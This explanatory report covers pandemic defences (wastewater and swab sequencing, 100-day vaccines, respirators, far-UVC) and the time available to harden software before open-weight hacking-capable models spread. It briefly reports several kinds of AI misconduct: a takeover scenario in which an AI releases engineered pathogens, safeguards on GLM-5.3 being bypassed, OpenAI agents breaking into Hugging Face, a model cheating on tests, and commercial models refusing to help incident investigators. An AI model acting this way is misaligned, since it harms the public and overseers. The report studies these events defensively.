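The Observatory divides the cost into a price per read and a price for collecting and processing each sample. For example, if a billion reads cost $2,000 and each sample costs $500, one sample a week would cost $2,500. Spreading the same billion reads over seven daily samples would cost $5,500, but the laboratory would no longer have to wait up to a week for fresh material.

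Nasal swabs can be sequenced instead of sewage. They contain a larger share of respiratory virus, so they need less sequencing, but each swab covers only one person. If 0.1 per cent of a city is infected, a pool of 200 random swabs has only an 18 per cent chance of including an infected person. At 1 per cent, the chance is 87 per cent. In one of the Observatory's simulations, sequencing swabs was about twice as sensitive as sequencing wastewater for a virus shed like the Covid virus, though the two methods used different sequencing machines. A city could sensibly use both, because swabs sometimes catch a very early case by luck and wastewater covers far more people.

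### What an earlier alert is worth

If infections double every three days, they multiply by 2^(7/3), or about five, in a week. If an alert comes a week earlier, about a fifth as many people are infected at that point, for example 1,000 instead of 5,000. Contact tracers then have a much better chance of finding everyone, and there is more time to distribute masks and vaccines.

By the same arithmetic, more sequencing is an expensive way to gain time. Ten times as many reads bring the alert forward by only about ten days, because the outbreak grows tenfold in that time. A laboratory that cut its turnaround from two weeks to four days would gain as much without any extra reads. AI might help here by checking suspicious results overnight, but it can't transport the samples to the laboratory.

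Officials can also lose the time the laboratory has saved. If they argued for two weeks about whether an alert was real, infections would grow about 25-fold in that time. A government needs to decide before an outbreak what evidence justifies action and who can order it.

### What exists and what its designers want

The Observatory's founders wanted comprehensive sequencing at sites throughout the world. Existing public programmes are much narrower. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up an American wastewater network in 2020 that mainly tests for pathogens officials have chosen in advance. It can track a known disease well, but it would probably miss a new one until somebody designed a test. The agency's airport programme, which began in 2021, collects swabs from volunteers and wastewater from aircraft. It covers a likely route for a new infection, but only at some airports.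 The Observatory, now SecureBio Detection, still aims to find new pathogens before they spread widely.

A larger network looks affordable for a government. At the illustrative price of $2,000 per billion reads, ten billion reads a week would cost about $1 million a year at each site, or about $100 million a year for a hundred sites, not including samples and staff.

Governments and AI companies are already spending comparable sums on biosecurity, but not necessarily on detection. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Gronvall would like more money for vaccines and hospital preparations, which help against both natural and engineered pandemics. Surveillance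 also helps against both, so a government could justify paying for it without believing that a misaligned AI will ever release a virus.

Monitoring has to start before the danger is obvious. The Observatory's method compares each week's sequences with a record of what is normal at that site. Because many viruses are seasonal, a new site would need at least a year of samples to establish that record.

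## Can vaccines, masks and clean air contain an engineered outbreak?

Suppose sequencing detects a new virus when 1,000 people have caught it. If infections kept doubling every three days, the total would pass the world's population on day 69. A real epidemic slows before then because it runs out of people to infect, but a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would come too late for most people. If masks and cleaner air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, about 32,000 people would have caught the virus by day 100, and a vaccine could protect nearly everyone else.

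### A vaccine in 100 days

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, set the goal of having a vaccine authorised for first use and ready to be produced at scale within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first Covid vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, took 326 days from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. Even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days, vaccinating the world would take much longer.

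CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) allows about 30 days to design a vaccine and make the first batches, 60 to test it and 10 to get it approved.

| Stage | Time allowed | Where AI helps | What still sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | As little as 2 days, if a similar vaccine exists | Choosing what the vaccine should target, mostly before an outbreak | Knowledge of the virus family |
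| First batches | The rest of the first 30 days | Improving recipes for familiar types of vaccine | Production, quality checks, samples from patients |
| Trials | About 60 days | Mostly proposals so far | Recruiting volunteers; waiting for their immune systems to respond |
| Approval | About 10 days | Mostly proposals so far | Regulators' judgement of the risks |
| Mass production and delivery | Starts early and continues after day 100 | Mostly proposals so far | Factories, raw materials, refrigeration, health workers, public trust |

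The plan saves time by doing as much as possible before the outbreak. Researchers would develop prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses, then replace one component when a new virus from that family appeared. Because they would already have safety data on the prototype, they could begin human trials while animal studies were still running. Manufacturers would keep "warm" factories staffed and start production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

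Accepting weaker evidence saves the most time. The trials would mainly measure volunteers' immune responses, and regulators would authorise the vaccine for people at high risk before knowing how many infections it prevented. That is a reasonable risk during a deadly outbreak, but a vaccine can produce plenty of antibodies and still protect poorly. CEPI thinks the 100-day route should be used only if the right safeguards are in place.

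The schedule also leaves little room for delay. The whole first phase is scheduled to take 30 days, but CEPI allows five to seven weeks just to make the trial batches, even with a familiar technology. Combining the best practices available in 2022 would have produced a vaccine in 250 to 300 days. Planners expect to reach 100 days only if a well-tested vaccine already exists for a very similar pathogen. They allow 150 to 180 days for a pathogen related to one of the prototypes, and at least 200 to 230 days for one unrelated to any prototype. A designed pathogen might not resemble a prototype, so defenders can't count on the fastest case.

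Having doses in storage is faster still. When Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out in Rwanda in 2024, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within 10 days because a developer already had doses. But a stored vaccine has to work against the pathogen that is spreading, and there may not be one for a new pathogen.

By January 2026 the target was "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). The secretariat also tracks similar targets for drugs and diagnostic tests. It found that tests routinely miss the 100-day mark too. More than 90 per cent of the people it consulted about tests called access to patient samples a critical constraint.

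### Which stages AI has shortened

AI has helped most with vaccine design, which was already the fastest stage of an emergency response. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so faster design could have brought that vaccine forward by at most two days.

AI can save more time when nobody knows what a vaccine should target. Lbachir BenMohamed, an immunologist at the University of California, Irvine, used machine learning to compare 15 million coronavirus sequences and find ten proteins that hardly vary between them. Animal studies narrowed the ten to three, which his team used in a vaccine meant to work against the whole coronavirus family. He told CIDRAP News (*Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*) that this took about four years and would have taken three times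 as long without AI. His estimate is untested, and he is vice president of research at a company in the field, but saving years is plausible for this kind of search.

A similar vaccine, from the University of Cambridge and its spin-out DIOSynVax, was the first with an active ingredient derived entirely from computer modelling to be tested in humans. The ingredient combines features shared by a large group of coronaviruses, including some that have yet to infect humans, according to University Hospital Southampton's *New AI-designed ‘universal vaccine’ could protect against future virus outbreaks* (2026). Drug Discovery News reports that the vaccine appeared safe but produced only a modest immune response. The trial did not establish whether it would prevent infection.

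CEPI has also backed the use of AI to design vaccine ingredients against H5N1 bird flu before the virus spreads easily between people, as it describes in *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design*. Its most ambitious project is the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, in which AI agents would help with tasks from tracking pathogens to preparing documents for regulators. The engine is not yet fully operational, according to Carter and Olsen in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*.

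Better vaccine designs may just lengthen the queue for laboratory testing. Peter McCaffrey, who directs AI work at the University of Texas Medical Branch, expects a "huge amplification of the bottleneck" because somebody still has to make each candidate, put it in a mouse and measure what happens. Software maintainers face the same bottleneck with AI-written bug reports. Robots could eventually do much of the laboratory work, but they couldn't speed up a volunteer's immune response, which usually takes two to three weeks to develop fully, and longer if a second dose is needed. CEPI hopes researchers can find earlier signs in the blood that a vaccine is working, and AI might help.

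Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers would show whether a vaccine works sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease. Splitting Infinity's *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* recommends such challenge trials. CEPI notes that developing a suitable trial for a new disease currently takes too long. It would also be hard to justify infecting anyone with a lethal pathogen that has no treatment.

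Drugs could protect people until a vaccine is ready. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that one long-acting influenza drug gave about 76 per cent protection over a season in a trial of 5,000 adults. Such a drug works without the body having to build its own immunity first. The secretariat aims to have at least two drugs ready for mid-stage trials against each priority virus family, but companies have dropped several candidates and most of the rest are at an early stage.

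### What 100 days would have saved during Covid

*Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many lives a vaccine would have saved if it had arrived on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The researchers fitted a model of the pandemic to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, then ran it again with every vaccination campaign starting 232 days earlier but proceeding at its real pace.

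In the model, 8.33 million fewer people died by the end of 2021, about 4.8 million of them in lower-middle-income countries such as India. Low-income countries avoided only 260,000 deaths, probably in part because an early start helps less where few doses arrive. By the end of 2021, more than 90 countries had vaccinated less than 40 per cent of their people. When Barnsley and colleagues also assumed that every country had an uninterrupted supply and a stronger health system, the number of deaths avoided rose by about 2.7 million to 11.01 million, with no further improvement in the science.

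These figures assume that governments kept lockdowns and other restrictions in place for as long as they actually did. If governments had lifted restrictions sooner because people were vaccinated, the early vaccine would have saved 5.76 million lives and cut national restrictions by a combined 12,600 days across countries. The model leaves out China. CEPI helped fund the study, but the funders had no role in the analysis.

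The estimate is a poor guide to an engineered outbreak. By April 2020 restrictions had slowed Covid enough that most people had yet to catch it and could still benefit from a vaccine. A more contagious virus could leave far fewer people uninfected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the share of Americans with antibodies from a past infection rose from about 34 per cent in December 2021 to about 58 per cent in February 2022, as the Omicron variant spread. Roughly a quarter of the country caught the virus in under 100 days, although most people were vaccinated.

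### Respirators

Protective equipment can work from the first day of an outbreak because it doesn't depend on identifying the pathogen. A respirator seals against the face, so nearly all the air the wearer breathes passes through its filter. The common disposable type, the N95, must stop at least 95 per cent of test particles. *Elastomeric* respirators are reusable rubber ones with replaceable filters, and the best filters stop at least 99.97 per cent. Leaks around the edge matter more than the filter, so American workplace rules give half-face respirators of both types the same rating, a tenfold reduction in what a properly fitted wearer inhales.

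Public mask campaigns achieve much less, because many people wear masks badly or not at all. In a randomised trial in about 600 Bangladeshi villages, giving out free masks and promoting them raised proper use from 13 to 42 per cent and reduced confirmed symptomatic Covid by about 9 per cent (Abaluck et al., 2022). The trial used cloth and surgical masks, which leak far more than respirators. People might wear masks more diligently during a deadlier outbreak.

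Respirators are safe for most people but uncomfortable to wear for a full shift, and some people with lung disease can't tolerate them. Many reusable models protect the wearer well but release the wearer's breath through a valve without filtering it, so they do less to protect others if the wearer is infected.

Cost is a small obstacle. Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, found that reusable respirators cost about a tenth as much per month as disposable ones. If a respirator with spare filters cost $40, a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $2 billion. At the start of the Covid pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95s, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year. A reusable respirator can replace hundreds of disposable ones, but workers need to have it, and know that it fits, before an outbreak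 starts.

### Filtration and far-ultraviolet light

Cleaning the air protects people who forget their masks. If the virus is well mixed through a room, the amount in the air depends on how fast the room removes it:

share of virus remaining = original removal rate ÷ (original rate + added rate)

If a classroom's ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a portable cleaner that filters the equivalent of four more changes an hour leaves 2/6, or a third, as much virus in the air as ventilation alone. Adding a second identical cleaner leaves 2/10, or a fifth, so the second helps much less than the first.

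A high-efficiency (HEPA) filter stops at least 99.97 per cent of the particles used to test it. The evidence on infections is less impressive. Gettings and colleagues (2021) compared elementary schools in the US state of Georgia and found 39 per cent fewer Covid cases in those that had improved ventilation and 48 per cent fewer in those that had also added filters. The schools chose their own measures, so other precautions may explain some of the difference. Filters are very safe, and a portable unit costs from about a hundred to several hundred dollars. The most common problem is that people turn them down because of the noise.

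Far-UVC lamps emit light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Conventional germicidal lamps use a longer wavelength that can burn skin and eyes, so installers have to keep the light away from people. Eadie and colleagues (2022) ran far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber while continuously releasing bacteria. The lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by 98.4 per cent, equivalent to changing the air 184 times an hour.

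That result is impressive, but the chamber contained no people breathing on one another at close range. The benefit can be much smaller in practice. In a trial in South Australian aged-care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) installed conventional germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas and found about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that chance could explain. Residents could still infect each other in rooms without the lamps. The safety evidence for far-UVC is encouraging, including a 66-week study in which exposed mice developed no skin cancers, but there is little evidence on people exposed for decades. Far-UVC lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms need ventilation to remove it.

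Installing the lamps is a bigger obstacle than the technology. At $500 a lamp and four lamps a room, equipping a million rooms would cost $2 billion before labor. Governments couldn't install that many in the weeks after an alert, so they would have to do it beforehand for everyday benefits, such as fewer winter colds.

### Getting the reproduction number below one

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Suppose that it is 6, and that respirators and cleaner air each cut transmission by 60 per cent. If they work independently, each leaves 40 per cent of transmission, and the new number is

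6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.96

The outbreak shrinks slowly. A thousand infections lead to 960, then about 922, and the number halves after 17 rounds of infection, or 12 weeks at five days a round. If each measure cut transmission by 55 per cent instead of 60, each infected person would infect 1.2 others on average and the outbreak would grow.

Real measures overlap, so multiplying their effects is optimistic. People take off their respirators at home, where there are also unlikely to be germicidal lamps. If half of all transmission happens at home and neither measure affects it, the reproduction number falls only to

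6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 3.48

Air treatments overlap in another way. In the classroom above, a filter alone leaves a third of the virus, and so would a lamp that added the same removal rate. Together they leave a fifth, rather than the ninth that multiplying would give, because the lamp often inactivates virus that the filter would have caught.

Measures that only partly reduce transmission still lower the share of people who must be vaccinated. With a reproduction number of 6, a vaccine that completely blocked infection would have to reach 83 per cent of people before the outbreak shrank. If partial measures cut that number to 3.48, the vaccine would have to reach 71 per cent. Adding quarantine and fewer gatherings could lower the requirement further, although governments may find it hard to maintain such restrictions for months.

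### What the plans cost and who has paid

*Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, is the best-known plan for defending against deliberate pandemics. Esvelt plans for a future in which thousands of people could start one. Governments would delay that future by screening DNA orders and discouraging research that identifies new pandemic-capable viruses, and would detect outbreaks with untargeted sequencing. He expects a deliberate attack to spread too fast for vaccines, so his defence relies mainly on excellent protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal light in buildings. If the people who run food, water and power supplies can work safely, everyone else can stay at home until the outbreak ends.

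Official plans put more of their money into medicine. In September 2021 the White House proposed a $65.3 billion programme over seven to ten years, with more than a third for vaccines. The following year the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, which Congress did not approve. A bipartisan American commission had suggested $10 billion a year for a decade. The respirators in the earlier example would cost $2 billion, far less than any of these plans.

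CEPI sought $3.5 billion for its plan to develop vaccines in 100 days, but governments and foundations had pledged only a little over $1.5 billion by May 2022, according to Healio (2022). Devex reports a separate appeal for $2.5 billion that covers health threats made worse by AI.

Spending has since fallen. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that funding for research on treatments fell by 39 per cent in the 2024 financial year, after a 63 per cent fall the year before. Funding for vaccine research fell by 8 per cent. Research on diagnostic tests for priority diseases other than Covid received just $17 million worldwide. In 2025 the US government closed a $577 million network of antiviral research centres and cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027.

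AI companies could replace some of this money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab support that could be worth more than ten times the yearly spending on those diagnostic tests. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That is several times what CEPI has asked for, but it covers far more than pandemics. The following month OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that wants to use AI to prepare treatments before new biological threats appear. Most of this money goes to research, but somebody also has to buy respirators or lamps by the million.

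### Buterin's case that defence can cope

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that these defences could defeat even a superhuman AI's biological attack. It responds to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens and then kills them. Buterin suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest immune boost by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he concludes that a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

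The factors are guesses, and the same overlap affects them. Each person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, so cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would stop the disease, but a factor of 10 would not. If the better air reached only the places where 70 per cent of transmission happens, its factor would fall from 4 to about 2.1, and the total from 18 to about 9.5. Measles would then still spread, with each person infecting about 1.6 others.

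Buterin's stronger point is that the scenario gives extraordinary technology to the attacker alone. He argues that if the leading AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install filters and lamps. He also argues that protection need not be complete, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing. He accepts that a full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and his argument requires that the attacker can't hack the defences or talk people out of building them.

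If several pathogens were released at once, each would need its own vaccine, and the developers would compete for the same laboratories, volunteers and factories. Doctors might also struggle to tell the diseases apart. Respirators and clean air have a clear advantage because they work on all airborne pathogens at once. This supports both Esvelt's emphasis on protective equipment and Buterin's on air, but they disagree about how much warning to expect. Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would make a secret release very hard to hide. Esvelt's plan includes sequencing too, but also prepares for an attack that has already reached many cities by the time it is detected.

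People would find it harder to take a slow-acting pathogen seriously. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it in 1981, because infected people usually stay well for years. Nobody would wear a respirator against a disease that had not yet made anyone ill. Lamps and filters that were already running would still slow the pathogen if it were airborne, but detecting it before the first patients fell sick would require sequencing. Developing vaccines faster may not be enough, since there is still no HIV vaccine after more than forty years of work.

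Buterin explicitly leaves out *mirror life*, which may be the most serious gap. The molecules of all known organisms have a consistent handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would have molecules of the opposite handedness. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that immune systems might largely fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check might not attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water and infect animals and plants as well as people.

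Buterin thinks it is intuitively clearer how to defend against mirror life, and he doubts that mirror life could deliver a sudden, complete victory. Adamala and colleagues are much less hopeful. Drugs might protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and farm, and getting the reproduction number between people below one would not remove bacteria that live in the soil. They judged that making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody try to make one and that funders refuse to support work towards it.

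## Is there time to harden before reckless systems appear?

The window for hardening runs from when careful developers start using a new AI capability for defence until somebody else has the same capability without safeguards. For finding and exploiting software flaws, it opened on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026).

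That window may have closed before September. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview have now arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time.

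If Z.ai kept to its schedule, Glasswing's first partners had about 143 days. The power, water and healthcare organisations that joined in June had less than three months.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare.

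Toner argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any given ability gets cheaper. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but stopping everyone from getting a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, means watching more people each year. She thinks that trying to do this indefinitely would fail and would damage freedom in the process. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck.

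Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with short, targeted delays and better forecasts. Forecasts help because people can start preparing for a capability before anyone has it. Much of that preparation, such as stockpiling protective equipment or training water company staff, needs no AI. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

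Toner thought that models that could help novices make known pathogens were already close enough to start work on defenses. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear sign that novices could do it, so defenders may have had more time than she feared.

She acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. Her argument is about people misusing AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that try to take control.

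### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best available estimate of how long a window lasts is the lag between frontier models and open-weight ones, because developers lose control of open-weight models on release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On long attacks against simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

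Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months for general ability as of May 2026. The lag seems longer for cyber ability. Epoch's October figure for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had earlier found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

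Barry's figure puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. This seems to contradict Anthropic's claim, but the tests measure different skills. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser.

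GLM-5.3 seems further behind closed models at carrying out whole attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, each a series of dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) says that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in a closed model released in December 2025, about eight months earlier. The time before open models match Mythos Preview may therefore have run out for writing exploits but not for its other abilities. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to warn people about a free competitor.

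Benchmarks may misstate the lag in either direction. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Memorisation can also inflate a model's score. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, it found that GLM-5.3's memory of the code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, but doing so makes a good score weaker evidence of how a model would perform on unfamiliar software. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

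How far a six-month lag puts open models behind depends on how fast the frontier moves. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates Mythos Preview, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months. Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. It also estimated the lag at 5.7 months, which would mean that open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

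Averages like these can hide sudden jumps. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, produced some of the largest jumps it has seen. It also says the earlier lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match them.

An attacker can also make up for an older model by spending more. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes) instead of two million, the length of task it could complete with 50% success rose from about 3.1 hours of expert work to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's growth rate, that gain equals ten months of progress, so an attacker whose model is several months older might still match a defender who spends less.

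### Why a reckless developer might keep a different timetable

The lag between closed and open models shows when a capability becomes free to download, which may have little to do with when a reckless developer builds something dangerous. That developer could be a leading company or could steal a leading company's model, and in either case there would be no lag. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the lag gave Hugging Face no time to prepare.

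Reckless systems could also take longer to appear. A misaligned system might need to be far more capable than GLM-5.3 to threaten human control, and a developer that mostly copies others may struggle to build one. Many developers use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at attacking software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. If that is right, a company that withholds its best cyber model from the public also makes it harder to copy.

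Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch thinks the true gap is probably larger for this reason. An unreleased model adds to the defenders' lead only if someone is using it for defence.

The cyber figures don't cover biology. AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities, and a misaligned system could be ahead in one field and behind in another.

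### Which tasks fit inside the window?

Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for the time available to harden software, though it could be much less. The table compares this with the times given in the evidence on each kind of hardening, except for the Firefox search, where the time comes from Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. The figure for buildings is a rough calculation that assumes 1,000 crews each fit lamps in two rooms per working day.

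| Task | Time needed | Does it fit in four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| Search a large program for flaws | Two weeks for a first batch in Firefox | Yes |
| Write and release a patch | Two weeks on average for serious Glasswing flaws; most of those reported by May had no known patch five months later | Only where maintainers have time |
| Install the patch on ordinary computers | 43 days for a typical organisation to finish | Mostly; some machines never get it |
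| Update industrial and medical devices | Often years | No |
| Prove an encryption library correct | 11.4 hours, with the main specifications already written | Yes |
| Rewrite one large program in a safer language | 11 days for Bun | Yes, with good tests and a willing owner |
| Rewrite 100 million lines of shared code | Several years, under the Great Refactor proposal | No |
| Bring in DNA screening rules | 11 months from the US policy's publication to full effect | No |
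| Start wastewater sequencing at a new site | At least a year to learn what is normal | No |
| Develop a vaccine once a pathogen appears | 100 days at best; at least 200 to 230 if it is unlike any prototype | Only with a prototype ready |
| Fit germicidal lamps in a million rooms | About two years | No |

The tasks that fit in the window are mostly work that an AI system can do on a computer. The rest depend on events that a more capable model can't speed up, such as a factory shutting down for maintenance or a year's winter viruses passing through the sewers. Those tasks have to start before the window opens, based on a forecast. Vaccines are a special case because work on a specific vaccine can't start until the pathogen appears. The prototype has to be finished beforehand, and one AI-assisted search for suitable vaccine targets took about four years.

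Even if there is time for each task separately, there may not be time to do them one after another. If a patch takes two weeks and a typical organisation then takes 43 days to install it everywhere, fixing a flaw takes 57 days from the report. Out of 143 days, that leaves 86 for finding the flaw, checking it and telling the maintainers, so the last useful report would have gone out around 2 July. Assuming that Anthropic reported flaws at a steady rate between its May and November counts, about half of its 5,087 reports came after that date. Two weeks is probably optimistic for a patch. The programmer jyn likewise argued in *A year to fix security* that Glasswing was running out of time and that the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

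Late repairs are also riskier than early ones. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. It produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The fastest took 12 hours and none took more than 48, while Firefox sends out updates weekly. The same approach failed against Chrome, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying.

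Before open models could use a published fix to find and exploit the flaw it repairs, few attackers had the skill to do so within days, so Mozilla could publish fixes before shipping them at little risk. Now attackers may be able to exploit a flaw before its fix ships. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

### Who should get the head start?

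OpenAI has a programme similar to Glasswing, called Daybreak. Firefox best illustrates the case for restricting access in this way. Mozilla made 423 fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Everyone who updated the browser benefited, even without access to Mythos. Giving access to a few partners that maintain widely used software can therefore protect a very large number of users.

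They can't protect everything those users run, though. A small company's own website, permissions and forgotten test server are outside the partners' reach, and the company can't scan them with a model it isn't allowed to use. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers rather than controlled by a few closed-model companies. Z.ai is selling a rival product, but some defenders have the same complaint. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of the security firm Hacktron call it risky to rely on frontier models, because a government may restrict exports or a developer may add hidden limits that make the model worse at security work.

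Both fears have some basis. In June, Washington blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. Defenders outside the United States could download GLM-5.2 at the time but couldn't use Fable. After the July break-in, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

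Price matters to small organisations too, and cheaper models lower costs for attackers as well as defenders. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2, $85 with comparable Claude models, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

Giving everyone the model on the same day would still favour attackers for a while, because they can put it to use sooner. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and by late that month hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* compares a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week, with a hospital, which can't change its defences that quickly.

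The stronger criticism of Glasswing is that it widened access too slowly. Curl got its 45 OSS Scanner findings on 5 November, more than two months after GLM-5.3's weights were due. Restricting a model makes sense while attackers have nothing like it. Once they have a comparable model, the restriction mostly keeps out honest users who won't bother to work around it, and there is little reason to make a small hospital wait for access.

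Some people doubt that the head start mattered much. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little had visibly changed.

A run of serious flaws then became public within a week, and security specialists began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software.

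His evidence was always hard to interpret, because defenders had spent almost five months making repairs before GLM-5.3 arrived. We can't infer much from a quiet September about what April would have been like without those repairs. The quiet doesn't prove that the repairs worked, either. As far as anyone knew, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unpatched, so attackers may have been slow to start.

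### When a defender's discovery leaks

Even when restricted access keeps a model from attackers, its findings can leak. Two of the Black October flaws were in PHP, the language behind a reported 70 per cent of websites, and could let an outsider take control of a server. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that two groups of defenders found them, one using OpenAI's models and the other using Google's. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody had made it work. Details leaked before there was a patch, and volunteers had to rush to finish one. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands before the leak to millions after it.

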